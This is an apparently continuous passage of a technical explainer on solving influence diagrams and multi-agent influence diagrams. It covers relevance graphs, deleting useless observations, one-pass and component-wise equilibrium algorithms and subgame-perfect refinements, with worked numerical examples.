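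Koller and Milch prove more generally that under perfect recall, a player's later decision never relies on an earlier one. Every path from the dummy parent must pass through the earlier decision. The remembered choice closes the path if it continues forwards, and the remembered observation closes it if it turns back to one of the decision's parents. Perfect recall therefore implies sufficient recall.

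### Soundness, completeness and running time

The test is sound, meaning that if B is not s-reachable from A, then A does not rely on B in any game with that graph, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. It is also complete, meaning that if B is s-reachable from A, then A relies on B in at least one game with that graph. In other games with the same graph, A may not rely on B, because the probabilities and payoffs can make B's effect too small to change the best choice at A.

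When the pig breeder keeps no records, the pig's health is hidden at the third visit, so open paths lead from both earlier treatment decisions to the sale price. The relevance graph therefore has arrows from the third decision to the other two, but with the example's numbers, the third decision doesn't rely on either of them.

An injection at the third visit gains 180 kroner on average if the pig is ill and loses 30 if it is healthy, so it pays when the chance of illness is above 1/7, or about 0.14. Before the third test, this chance ranges from 0.156 if the breeder has always treated to 0.389 if the breeder never has. After the test, it is at least 0.60 if the result is positive and at most 0.12 if it is negative. This is why the direct policy was best at the third visit in all 64 profiles.

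No test that uses only the graph could safely rule out any of the reported arrows, because for each one, some choice of tables makes the dependence real. A superfluous arrow does not lead to a wrong equilibrium, but it can create a cycle in the relevance graph, which makes the game look harder to solve than it is.

Testing decisions in pairs is enough to rule out joint effects. If A relies on neither B nor C, A's best policy stays best even when the policies at both B and C change. Koller and Milch show this by changing one policy at a time. A's policy is still best after the change at B, and so it is still best after the change at C. In a later paper they state the result for profiles that give every option some probability, which avoids trouble with contexts that never occur.

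A single search finds every decision that A relies on. It starts from A's marked payoff nodes and spreads along open paths. Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm does this in time proportional to the number of nodes. Building the whole relevance graph takes one search per decision, so the total time grows at most with the square of the number of nodes.

### Deleting useless observations with one payoff

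D-separation can also identify observations that a decision maker has no use for. Deleting the information arcs from those observations before solving the diagram reduces the number of contexts each policy has to cover.

Lauritzen and Nilsson call an arc from a node to a decision nonrequisite if the decision and its other parents d-separate that node from every payoff node downstream of the decision. The decision then has a best policy that does not depend on the node, whatever the other policies are. In one of their examples, a pig breeder also learns the previous month's true health, test result and treatment, which gives 16 contexts at the third visit. The previous test result is useful only as evidence of the previous month's health, which the breeder now knows, so its arc can be deleted, leaving eight contexts.

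Deleting one arc can make another nonrequisite, so we repeat the test until every remaining arc is requisite. An arc that is nonrequisite stays nonrequisite when other arcs are deleted, so the order of deletion does not matter and every LIMID has a unique minimal reduction. A set of policies that is optimal in the reduced diagram is also optimal in the original, so the deletions never lower the best achievable payoff. Similarly, if changing the policy at any single decision cannot improve the payoff in the reduced diagram, it cannot do so in the original.

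### Deleting observations in games

With several players, deleting one player's observation can also affect how the others behave. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, call a reduced game safe if all its Nash equilibria are also equilibria of the original game. Some reductions are unsafe because a player who loses an observation also loses every deviation that uses it.

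Their test for a single decision is the same as Lauritzen and Nilsson's, except that it counts only the payoff nodes of the decision's owner. Deleting nonrequisite arcs step by step is safe in any game with sufficient recall, but it can delete too few. In one of their examples, a movie star and a robot choose between two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. Neither can simply ignore the sign, because the other might be using it to choose. But if both ignore it, neither can gain by looking.

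Milch and Koller therefore work in the opposite direction:

1. Delete every information arc.
2. At each decision, put back all the missing arcs, then delete any of them that are nonrequisite.
3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

In the restaurant game, this leaves both arcs out. The reduction is much larger in a version of the Road game in which each landowner chooses among three types of building. Owners can see every plot to the north and know which type suits their own land. An owner in the tenth row has 19 observations with three values each, which makes more than a billion contexts. Step-by-step deletion removes no arcs, because each owner wants to predict the neighbour across the road, who can see the same buildings. Starting from no arcs leaves each owner observing at most the two plots immediately to the north and the suitability of their own land, which makes at most 27 contexts.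 If the relevance graph has no cycles, the two methods always give the same result.

The proof that the new method is safe also needs sufficient recall. Suppose a player could gain in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the reduced game. Under sufficient recall, the player's own decisions form no cycle, so the player can build a best response one decision at a time, working backwards. At each decision, some best policy ignores the deleted observations. The player could therefore use the resulting strategy to gain in the reduced game too, which contradicts the assumption that the profile was an equilibrium there.

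Without sufficient recall, the method can discard observations that are useful only together. Suppose a player sees a coin, writes "heads" or "tails" on a note, and forgets what the coin showed. Later the player reads the note and wins 1 for naming the right face. With both information arcs deleted, the player can only guess, and wins half the time. Restoring one arc alone doesn't improve on this, because the note helps only if the player sees the coin before writing it and reads it later. The method therefore restores neither arc, although a player with both would always win. Step-by-step deletion keeps both, because each is requisite while the other is present.

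Milch and Koller's own example of this danger has a flaw. A movie star chooses a restaurant, forgets the choice, and chooses again a week later, with a small reward for choosing the same one. Only the star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, so by going there both times the star stays unpredictable and always collects the reward. Milch and Koller delete this information and report that the only equilibrium left is for the star and the robot to choose at random. But the star could then gain by picking one restaurant for both nights. The random profile is therefore not an equilibrium, although, as in the game between Ann and Ben, no player can gain by changing a single decision. The reduced game has no equilibrium in separate policies, while the original has one.

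Even a safe deletion can lose equilibria, including the best one. Suppose the star no longer minds the robot and just wants the better food. The robot knows which restaurant has it but only wants to eat with the star. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing. In the best equilibrium, the robot goes to the restaurant with the better food and the star follows.

The robot's information about the food is nonrequisite, because the food does not affect the robot's payoff and the star cannot see which restaurant is better. Once we delete that information, the star can learn nothing about the food from the robot's choice, so observing that choice becomes nonrequisite for the star too. If each restaurant is equally likely to have the better food, the star now chooses the better one only half the time.

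This happens because the test checks only whether the robot would lose by ignoring the food. If the star always follows, the robot has company at either restaurant, so ignoring the food hurts only the star. Milch and Koller suggest looking for a criterion that checks whether any player would lose, but leave defining it to future work.

Both methods of deletion can remove arrows from the relevance graph, and neither ever adds one. Before the deletions, the star's decision relies on the robot's, because the robot's policy determines what the robot's choice reveals about the food. The robot's decision also relies on the star's, so there is a cycle. Afterwards, the robot's decision still relies on the star's, but not the other way around. The deletions make the game easier to solve, but they also remove its best equilibrium.

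## Games solved in one ordered pass

If a game's relevance graph has no cycles, local policy iteration can find a Nash equilibrium by updating each decision only once. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give every decision a uniform policy, in which each option has the same probability in every context.
2. Put the decisions in an order in which each one comes after all the decisions it relies on.
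3. Update them in that order. In each context, choose a single option with the highest expected payoff for the decision's owner.

Such an order exists exactly when the relevance graph has no cycles. We can find it by repeatedly picking a decision that relies only on decisions already picked. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes the same order, in which we can optimise each decision once the decisions it relies on have policies, regardless of the other decisions.

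The procedure starts from random policies and produces an equilibrium in pure policies. Koller and Milch proved that it works for players with perfect recall, starting from any profile that gives every option a nonzero probability. Fox and colleagues proved, also by optimising one decision at a time, that these games have a pure equilibrium even without perfect recall.

If every player sees all the earlier moves, we can update the decisions in reverse order of play, as in backward induction on game trees. In other games, the update order can differ from the reverse order of play. In Tree Killer, the last decision is about the patio, but we update Bob's decision about the doctor first.

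### Tree Killer with numbers

Suppose the tree gets sick with probability 0.8 if Alice poisons it and 0.1 if she doesn't. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if nobody treats it and 0.3 if a doctor does, while a healthy tree always survives. Bob pays 2 if he hires the doctor and loses 10 if the tree dies. A patio is worth 10 to Alice if the tree dies and −2 if it survives. Poisoning the tree costs her 1.

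Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, so we update it first. His expected payoffs are as follows.

| State of the tree | Call the doctor | Do not call |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | −2 − 0.3 × 10 = −5 | −0.9 × 10 = −9 |
| Healthy | −2 | 0 |

Bob therefore calls the doctor only if the tree is sick.

The patio decision relies only on Bob's, so it comes next. Alice's poison decision is still random, with even odds, so all four of her contexts have some probability. The table leaves out the cost of poisoning because it is already fixed by then.

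| Did Alice poison the tree? | Did a doctor come? | Probability of the context | Build | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | −2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.45 | −2 | 0 |

A visit now means that the tree is sick, so the tree dies with probability 0.3 and a patio is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. If no doctor comes, the tree is healthy and will keep blocking the view. Alice therefore builds the patio only if the doctor came. Treatment makes the tree less likely to die, but the visit is still good news for her because it shows that the tree is sick.

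The last decision to update is whether Alice poisons the tree. If she does, a doctor comes with probability 0.8, and her expected payoff is 0.8 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.28. If she leaves it alone, her expected payoff is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, so she poisons it.

In this equilibrium Alice's expected payoff is 0.28 and Bob's is −4. Another pass would change nothing.

### Why one pass is enough

The proof has to show that each updated policy remains optimal after later updates, and that no player can gain by changing several policies at once.

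We number the decisions D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ in the order we update them. Decision Dₖ can rely only on decisions with smaller numbers. When we update Dₖ, those decisions already have their final policies, and decisions with larger numbers still have uniform ones.

Replacing the later decisions' uniform policies with any others cannot change the expected payoff of an option at Dₖ in a context that still occurs, because Dₖ does not rely on those decisions. It also cannot make a context possible if that context had probability zero when we updated Dₖ, because uniform policies already allow every option. The policy chosen for Dₖ therefore stays best whatever policies the later decisions use.

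In Tree Killer, Alice's last update raises the chance that the tree is sick from 0.45 to 0.8. Bob will see a sick tree more often, but when he does, calling the doctor is still worth −5 and not calling −9.

For the other half of the proof, suppose a player changes several policies while everyone else keeps their final ones. We can undo the changes one at a time, starting with the lowest-numbered decision. At each step, all lower-numbered decisions have their final policies, so the final policy for the current decision is best whatever the player does at higher-numbered decisions. Restoring it therefore cannot lower the player's payoff. Undoing all the changes returns the player to the final strategy, so the changes cannot have raised the payoff.

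For example, if Alice switched to never poisoning the tree and never building the patio, her payoff would be 0. Restoring her patio policy would raise it to 0.16, and then restoring the poisoning would raise it to 0.28. If she restored the poisoning first, her payoff would fall to −1 before it rose.

The argument relies only on the order of the decisions and on each update covering every context the later decisions could bring about, so the players don't need to remember anything. If two options tie, either leads to an equilibrium, although the choice can affect which one.

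An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Suppose Bob could commit to calling a doctor every autumn, whether or not the tree was sick. Alice would then learn nothing from the visit. If she poisoned the tree, it would die with probability only 0.24, and building would leave her with −0.12 after the cost of the poison. She would do better to leave the tree alone and not build. Bob would expect −2 − 0.03 × 10 = −2.3, which is much better than −4. But this is not an equilibrium, because Bob would save 2 by not calling a doctor to a healthy tree.

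### Extremal decisions and soluble diagrams

When there is only one payoff to maximise, the one-pass method finds the best possible combination of policies. Lauritzen and Nilsson reached this result differently, by looking for decisions they could settle without knowing anything about the other decisions.

A policy is optimum if it is best for its decision whatever the other policies are. Some decisions have no optimum policy, but every extremal decision must have one. A decision is extremal if its own value and its parents' values d-separate every payoff downstream of it from all the other decisions and their parents.

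An extremal decision always has an optimum policy, and any policy that is best when all other decisions use uniform policies is optimum. As in the proof for games, this is because the other policies cannot change the probabilities of the payoffs that the decision affects once the context and the chosen option are known.

We can fix an optimum policy for an extremal decision without ruling out every best plan. If we take any best plan and replace its policy for that decision with the optimum one, the payoff cannot fall, so the new plan is also best. We can then turn the decision into a chance node with the chosen policy as its probability table, which may make another decision extremal. A LIMID is soluble if we can repeat this until no decisions are left.

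Nilsson and Lauritzen show that every influence diagram with no forgetting is soluble. The last decision is extremal because its parents include all the earlier decisions and their parents. Once it becomes a chance node, the decision before it is extremal for the same reason, and so on back to the first decision.

We can leave the uniform policies out of the calculation and use only the chance tables and the policies already chosen. A uniform policy multiplies the weights of all the options by the same number, so it doesn't change which option has the largest weight. This also works when the players have different payoffs.

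Extremality is sufficient for a decision to have an optimum policy, but not necessary. In the example of the pig breeder without records, the third decision is not extremal but still has an optimum policy because of the particular numbers used.

Solubility is also slightly stricter than having a relevance graph without cycles. Suppose a firm has two shops, and each manager sees a local weather forecast before ordering stock. Sales at each shop depend on both forecasts and on that shop's own order. Neither decision is extremal, because sales at both shops depend on the forecast the other manager sees, so the diagram is not soluble. But neither manager needs to know how the other will order, so the relevance graph has no arrows, and one pass finds the best plan.

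### Using a soluble diagram to check a harder one

The LIMID for the pig breeder without records is not soluble, so Lauritzen and Nilsson use a soluble version to assess the plan worth 727 kroner. In this version, the breeder also learns the pig's true health, test result and treatment from the previous month. The extra information cannot lower the best achievable payoff, so the best payoff in the soluble version is an upper limit on the payoff in the original.

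Updating the third, second and first visits in that order gives the best plan. The breeder never treats at the first visit. At the second, the breeder treats if the pig was ill in month 1 and the new test is positive. At the third, the breeder treats if the pig was ill in month 2 or the new test is positive. This plan is worth 732 kroner, so the plan worth 727 is within 5 kroner of the best plan without records.

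The version with full records gives a tighter limit, 729, but becomes impractical as the number of visits grows. Once we delete the useless arcs from old test results, the breeder in the soluble version has only eight contexts at each visit after the first, however many visits there are.

Deleting useless observations can also make a diagram soluble. Suppose the breeder in the soluble version forgets the first test result at the second visit but remembers it at the third, when it is useless because the breeder knows how healthy the pig was in month 2. If the diagram keeps the arc from that result to the third decision, the third policy could still depend on it. At the second visit, the breeder would then want to guess the result from the first treatment, which requires knowing the first policy. The first two decisions would rely on each other, and removing the arc prevents this.

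Lauritzen and Nilsson's procedure therefore removes useless arcs as it goes. It finds an extremal decision, deletes the useless arcs into it, turns that decision into a chance node and repeats. If it finds no extremal decision, it deletes useless arcs into all the remaining decisions and searches again. It fails only if there is still no extremal decision and no useless arcs are left to delete.

### Why the starting policies matter

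The method can fail without the uniform start. Suppose a player chooses to stop or go and then, remembering that choice, picks 0 or 2. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Then 0 | Then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1 | 1 |
| **Go** | 0 | 2 |

The first choice depends on the second but not vice versa, so we update the second choice first. From a uniform start, the player goes half the time, which gives 0 a weight of 0 and 2 a weight of 1, so the player picks 2. Going is then worth 2 and stopping is worth 1, so the player goes.

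If we start from "stop, then 0", the player stops but would pick 0 after going. The second choice is never reached, so 0 and 2 both have zero weight there, and an update that changes a policy only for a higher payoff keeps the 0. At the first choice, stopping then gives 1 and going gives 0, so the player still stops. The procedure ends with a payoff of 1, even though the player has perfect recall and we used the right order.

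Any positive probability of going would avoid this. Contexts in long games can have very small probabilities. For example, a context that requires 30 particular results from fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion. A computer program that ignores small differences between weights could therefore mistake a real difference for a tie. Dividing each weight by the probability of its context avoids this error.

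Crowley describes the method as starting from a randomly set strategy for each player. This works if each strategy gives every option a positive probability, but not if it is a pure strategy picked at random, since that could be "stop, then 0". Fox and colleagues also start from an arbitrary profile, but in their proof they solve a separate small game for each combination of values that the rest of the game could produce. The player's second choice after going gets its own small game, so the starting policies don't prevent the method from finding an equilibrium.

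### Two errors that the example exposes

The stop-or-go game also tests the theory in the 2001 symposium version of Koller and Milch's paper. That version's definition of reliance lacks the clause, added later, about contexts that never arise. Picking 0 after going is a best policy if the player stops but not if the player goes, so the second choice relies on the first under this definition.

This contradicts two results in the same paper. The first is that the graph test never misses a case of reliance, but here the test finds no open path because the player remembers the first choice. The second is that, under perfect recall, a later decision never relies on an earlier one. The clause removes both contradictions by letting the player replace 0 with 2 in the unused context.

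Another of the paper's claims, Lemma 5, is false even with the clause. According to the lemma, if a single player has perfect recall and each of their policies is best given the others, the whole strategy is a Nash equilibrium, which with one player means that no other strategy gives a higher payoff. "Stop, then 0" meets the lemma's conditions but earns 1, while "go, then 2" earns 2.

In their proof, Koller and Milch take an alternative strategy and restore the original policies one at a time, starting with the last decision. They assume that no restoration lowers the payoff. But restoring the original second policy in "go, then 2" lowers the payoff from 2 to 0, because that policy was best only while the player stopped, and in the alternative strategy the player goes.

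The lemma is true if every policy is best in all the contexts that the player could bring about by changing their other policies. The paper's algorithm still works because it starts from policies that give every option some probability. When Milch and Koller later restated the result about irrelevant changes, they limited it to profiles of this kind.

Lauritzen and Nilsson had found the matching error in work on problems with a single payoff. They note that if the starting policies are deterministic, an extremal decision can have a policy that is best against them but not optimum. In the stop-or-go game, the second choice is extremal, and picking 0 after going is such a policy. According to Lauritzen and Nilsson, this makes one proposition and one theorem inaccurate in the 1994 version of Zhang, Qi and Poole's work on decision networks.

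### The right start in the wrong order

A uniform start is not enough if the updates come in the wrong order. Suppose poisoning lowers Alice's utility by 1.2 instead of 1. When the updates come in the right order, Bob's policy and the patio policy are the same as before. Poisoning is then worth 0.08 to Alice and leaving the tree alone is worth 0.16, so she leaves it alone.

We can also start from the same coin tosses but update the poisoning decision first, then the doctor, then the patio. While the doctor and patio decisions are still coin tosses, poisoning the tree is worth 0.68 to Alice and leaving it alone is worth −0.64, so she poisons it. Bob then decides to call a doctor only if the tree is sick, and Alice decides to build the patio only if the doctor has visited.

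But Alice has settled her patio policy only for the case in which she has poisoned the tree. The other case no longer arises, so her policy there is still a coin toss. When we reconsider the poisoning decision, leaving the tree alone seems to be worth −0.82, because she would then build half the time even if the tree was healthy. So she keeps poisoning it and gets 0.08. The procedure stops, although she could get 0.16 by changing both policies.

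The right order avoids this because the poisoning decision still has a uniform policy when we update the patio decision. Each decision keeps its uniform policy until we have updated all the decisions it relies on, so the contexts it could bring about still have positive probability when we update those decisions.

### Empty threats

In the stop-or-go game, the bad start leads to a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it can instead lead to an equilibrium that depends on an empty threat, one that the player would not want to carry out.

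Suppose a baker is deciding whether to open a shop in a village that already has a bakery. If the newcomer opens, the established baker can share the market or start a price war. In each pair of payoffs, the newcomer's is listed first.

| | Share | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 4, 5 | −3, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

The established baker sees whether the new shop has opened, so the newcomer's decision relies on the established baker's, but not the other way around. We therefore update the established baker first.

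Suppose we start with the newcomer staying out and the established baker planning a price war. The new shop never opens, so the plan doesn't affect the established baker's payoff, and the update leaves the plan in place. The newcomer then stays out, because opening would give it −3 instead of 0. Each player has only one decision, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if the new shop did open, a price war would give the established baker 1 instead of 5.

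From a uniform start, the newcomer opens half the time. Sharing then has a weight of 2.5 and a price war 0.5, so the established baker plans to share. The newcomer then opens, and the payoffs are 4 and 5.

The same thing happens in any game without cycles in its relevance graph. If a threat could influence a decision, that decision relies on the decision containing the threat, so we update the threat first. The threatened player is still choosing at random at that point, so every context that player could bring about has nonzero probability. An empty threat in such a context would lower the threatening player's expected payoff, so the update removes it. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, and Hammond and colleagues extend it to influence diagrams.

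A single pass can leave some policies undetermined in contexts that nobody has a reason to bring about. If the doctor cost 7 instead of 2, Bob would never call one, since even a sick tree would give him −10 with a doctor and −9 without. When we then updated Alice's patio policy, a visit would have probability zero, so she could have any policy for that case. The profile would still be an equilibrium, because Alice cannot make Bob call a doctor and Bob does not care whether she builds a patio.

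## Games whose decisions depend on each other in cycles

When two decisions depend on each other, no order of updates can make each policy final before the other is updated. But a cycle in the relevance graph need not include every decision in the game. Koller and Milch group the decisions that depend on each other and solve each group as a small game. They solve the groups in order, as the one-pass method does with single decisions.

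*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives an example in which three players put down coins at the same time. Players 2 and 3 play matching pennies with each other, while player 1 gets 1 if all three coins show heads and 0 otherwise. The decisions of players 2 and 3 rely on each other, and player 1's decision relies on both. Player 1's choice doesn't affect the other players' payoffs, so we can solve matching pennies first. In its equilibrium, players 2 and 3 each choose heads with probability 1/2. Heads then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/4 and tails gives 0, so player 1 chooses heads.

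### Solving one group at a time

A set of decisions is a strongly connected component of the relevance graph if we can get from any decision in it to any other by following the arrows. The algorithm uses the largest such sets, those that no further decision could join. A decision that is on no cycle forms a group by itself. The groups cannot rely on each other in a circle, because they would then be a single group, so we can always put them in order. The algorithm has six steps:

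1. Draw the relevance graph and split it into its largest strongly connected components.
2. Arrange these groups so that each relies only on groups that come after it.
3. Give every decision a policy in which each option has a positive probability, such as a uniform policy.
4. Start with the last group. Treat every decision outside it as a chance event that follows its current policy.
5. Convert this smaller game into a game tree, and use a general solver to find a Nash equilibrium in the group's policies.
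6. Install those policies, move back one group, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until every group has its final policies.

If every group contains only one decision, this is the one-pass method. In a larger group, updating one policy at a time can fail, so the solver in step 5 has to compare each player's whole plans for the group.

A group can have several equilibria, and the choice between them can affect the other groups. For example, if players 2 and 3 both wanted their coins to match, they could settle on heads or on tails, and player 1 would get 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Koller and Milch's algorithm returns one equilibrium of the whole game, while the version that Fox describes searches for all equilibria and finds almost all.

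### Why the groups' solutions fit together

Koller and Milch prove that the final profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player has perfect recall. The reasoning is the same as for the one-pass method, but applied to groups of decisions instead of single decisions.

After we solve a group, changing the policies in earlier groups affects only how often each context arises. At a player's first decision in the solved group, the best plan for the rest of the group stays the same in each context, so the group's policies are still an equilibrium.

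If a player changes policies in several groups, we can undo the changes one group at a time, starting with the last, and no step lowers the player's payoff.

Koller and Milch's own proof relies on their faulty Lemma 5, which this argument avoids.

Perfect recall also ensures that step 5 has a solution. Without it, a group may have no equilibrium in separate policies, as in Alice's game with the forgetful Bob. Fox shows that sufficient recall is enough to work backwards in this way.

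### The Road experiment

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a version of the Road game in which each landowner sees only the suitability of their own land and of the two plots immediately to the north. Each landowner's payoff also depends on what the owners across the road and directly to the south build.

Owners can see what their northern neighbours built, so they do not need to know those neighbours' policies. They do need to predict the owner across the road and the one to the south. With six owners, the relevance graph looks like this:

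```
North    [West 1] <---> [East 1]
             |              |
             v              v
         [West 2] <---> [East 2]
             |              |
             v              v
South    [West 3] <---> [East 3]
```

Each pair of owners who face each other forms a group. The southernmost pair relies on nobody else, so the algorithm starts there and works north.

In the experiment, each decision had three options and each plot had three levels of suitability. With four owners, the game tree has 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves. The strategic form, a table with an entry for every combination of pure strategies, is far larger. Each of the two southern owners has 27 contexts and therefore 3²⁷ pure strategies, while each of the two northern owners has three contexts and therefore 3³ = 27. Koller and Milch put the size of the table at about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, although their formula gives 3⁶⁰, or about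 4.2 × 10²⁸.

A single pair is much easier to solve. Both owners see the same two buildings to the north, so each of the nine possible combinations of buildings gives a separate game. In each of these games, an owner has only three contexts, one for each level of suitability, and 27 pure strategies.

Koller and Milch solved each group with Gambit, a general game solver. A game with 34 owners took about 1 hour and 21 minutes to solve, although its full tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves. The running time grew polynomially with the number of owners.

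That result dates from 2001, but later programs still split games in the same way. Fox timed one of these programs on larger versions of the coin game, with more pairs playing matching pennies. With nine players, the groups are four games of matching pennies and a single decision. Solving them separately was about 1,000 times faster than solving the whole tree, which has 512 leaves and cannot be split. *Multi Agent Influence Diagrams for DeFi Governance* (2024) also uses the algorithm.

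Another way to save time is to remove decisions before solving the game. In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos (2012) searches the graph for reasons a player might care which option they choose. If a decision has no such reason, we can ignore it when calculating an equilibrium. In some games this makes the calculation exponentially faster.

Splitting the relevance graph does not help if all the decisions form one large group. Koller and Milch left open whether a solver could also use the structure inside a group.

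### Following a path of easier games

Blum, Shelton and Koller developed such a solver in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, building on work by Govindan and Wilson. Their method adds a bonus to each player's payoff that depends only on the option that player picks. Large enough bonuses outweigh the game's own payoffs, so every player picks the option with the largest bonus. The method then reduces the bonuses and adjusts the policies so that they remain an equilibrium. When the bonuses reach zero, the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

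Suppose the players in matching pennies get bonuses for showing heads, 3λ for player 1 and 4λ for player 2. When λ = 1, heads is best for each player whatever the other does. As λ falls, both players still show heads in equilibrium until λ reaches 1/2. Player 2 then gets 1 from either face, because showing heads loses a penny but earns a bonus of 2, while showing tails wins a penny.

The method holds λ at 1/2 and lowers player 2's probability of heads from 1 to 1/8, where player 1 becomes indifferent too. It can then reduce λ again. As it does, player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + λ, and player 2 with probability 1/2 − 3λ/4. When λ reaches 0, both probabilities are 1/2.

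To stay on the path, the method uses an equation that only equilibria satisfy. Let σ be the list of all the players' probabilities, and let V(σ) be the payoff that each option would give its owner against the other players' policies. Let R turn any list of numbers into the nearest valid list of probabilities. Then σ is an equilibrium exactly when

σ = R(σ + V(σ)).

For example, suppose player 1 plays heads with probability 1/2 against an opponent who plays heads with probability 3/4. Player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 from heads and −1/2 from tails. Adding these payoffs to player 1's probabilities of heads and tails gives 1 and 0, which differ from 1/2 and 1/2, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

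When there are bonuses, the method adds them to V(σ). At each step, it calculates how a small change in each probability would affect every payoff in V(σ), then moves in the direction that keeps the equation true. For almost every choice of bonuses, the exact path reaches λ = 0 at least once. The path may turn back and cross zero again, which gives further equilibria.

If players move more than once, the bonuses go to complete sequences of a player's own moves. This version requires perfect recall and gives every sequence a small minimum probability (10⁻⁴ in the experiments). Without this minimum, players could have any policy in contexts that never arise, and the path could branch.

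Most of the computing time is spent calculating how the payoffs change with the probabilities. In a game tree, this means adding up terms for a huge number of leaves. Blum and colleagues calculate the same quantities from the graph by passing messages through a junction tree, as Lauritzen and Nilsson do for local policy iteration. In their tests, the time per step grew roughly with the cube of the number of players. They give no general upper bound on the number of steps.

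The tests of the method used two kinds of game in which all the decisions form a single group. One was a chain of up to 21 players whose payoffs depended on their own choices and their neighbours'. The other had up to nine landowners, who first planned a house or a store and then built one. Owners incurred a penalty if they departed from their plans, and they could receive an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan before building.

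The method found equilibria accurate to about 10⁻¹² in games of every size tested. Gambit and a tree-based version of the continuation method could handle only the smaller games, although the tree-based version was faster than Gambit. With nine landowners, the game tree would have about 67 million leaves.

Small numerical errors can push the method off its path and into a loop, and it then has to restart with new bonuses. Only two of the chain games needed a restart, but the games with eight landowners needed an average of 1.2 restarts.

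### Why the graph can have more subgames

A subgame is a part of a game that we can solve separately. In a tree, it starts at a single position and includes everything that can follow. It must contain all or none of each information set.

Hammond and colleagues define subgames in graphs by what each decision relies on. They take a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- If two nodes are in the set, so is every node on a directed path between them.
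- If a decision is in the set, so is every node whose policy or table could affect the best policy for that decision, as judged from the arrows.

They then fix the values of any outside nodes with arrows into the set. Each combination of values that can occur gives one subgame.

Every subgame in a tree has a counterpart in the graph, but the graph can have more. In the coin game, all the players move at the same time, so the only subgame in the tree is the whole game. In the graph, each game of matching pennies is also a subgame. A subgame in the graph can also leave out later moves that do not matter to the decisions it contains. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which the graph can be split in four ways but the tree cannot be split at all.

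These extra subgames can expose empty threats. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Fox changes the job-market game so that the firm cares whether a worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. A job raises the worker's payoff by 5, and getting a degree lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a worker with a degree, loses 2 by hiring a worker without one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody.

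If the firm plans to reject everyone, no worker will pay for a degree. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if a graduate did apply, the firm would do better to hire them.

The tree has no smaller subgame that could rule this equilibrium out. The firm cannot see a worker's temperament, so its positions after seeing a degree are in one information set, and no subgame can start at just one of them. In the graph, temperament does not matter to the firm's decision, so the decision and the firm's payoff form one subgame for workers with a degree and another for workers without. In the subgame for graduates, the firm has to hire. Both kinds of worker then get a degree, and hard workers receive a payoff of 4 while lazy ones receive 3.

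A profile that is subgame-perfect in the graph is also subgame-perfect in the tree, but the reverse is not always true. Fox notes that if any player lacks sufficient recall, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist, even in mixed strategies.

### Allowing for mistakes

A subgame-perfect equilibrium can still depend on nobody making a mistake. In another of Fox's examples, robot one fills orders in a warehouse and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two sees robot one's speed, then decides whether to patrol for breakages. Patrolling can get in robot one's way. The table gives robot one's expected payoff first.

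| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot one moves quickly** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Robot one moves slowly** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whether robot one moves quickly or slowly. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because after a slow move robot two would get 6 by staying put and only 5 by patrolling. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only after a quick move. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it may choose to move slowly.

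Trembling-hand perfection rules out the slow choice. We test a profile by giving every option a small minimum probability and finding an equilibrium of the changed game. The profile passes if such equilibria approach it as the minimums shrink to zero. If robot two makes the wrong choice with probability ε, robot one gets 2 + 2ε by moving quickly and 2 − ε by moving slowly, so it must move quickly.

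This test is especially useful inside a group of mutually dependent decisions, because the group does not split into smaller subgames. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two governments deciding simultaneously whether to launch cyberattacks on each other. In one equilibrium neither attacks, and in another both attack and both suffer damage. Only the second passes the test, because a government that might be attacked by mistake does better if it attacks too.

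The continuation method's minimum probabilities have a similar effect. As they shrink to zero, the equilibria it finds approach a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

### Generalised backward induction

Ordinary backward induction solves a tree one position at a time, which does not work when players cannot tell some positions apart. Generalised backward induction solves one subgame at a time instead. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, turn this idea into a practical algorithm for finite trees whose players have perfect recall:

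1. Find every position where a subgame starts.
2. Arrange the subgames by height, with those nearest the leaves at the bottom.
3. Solve the lowest subgames with a Nash solver and fix their policies.
4. Move up one level. In each subgame there, solve only for the information sets that do not yet have a policy.
5. Repeat until the whole tree has policies.

The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the solver is exact. Excluding the solver's time, the running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

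Konicki and colleagues use the algorithm in a program for games too large to write out in full. The program builds a simplified tree from simulations and solves it. It then uses deep reinforcement learning to train new policies against the solution, adds them to the tree and repeats.

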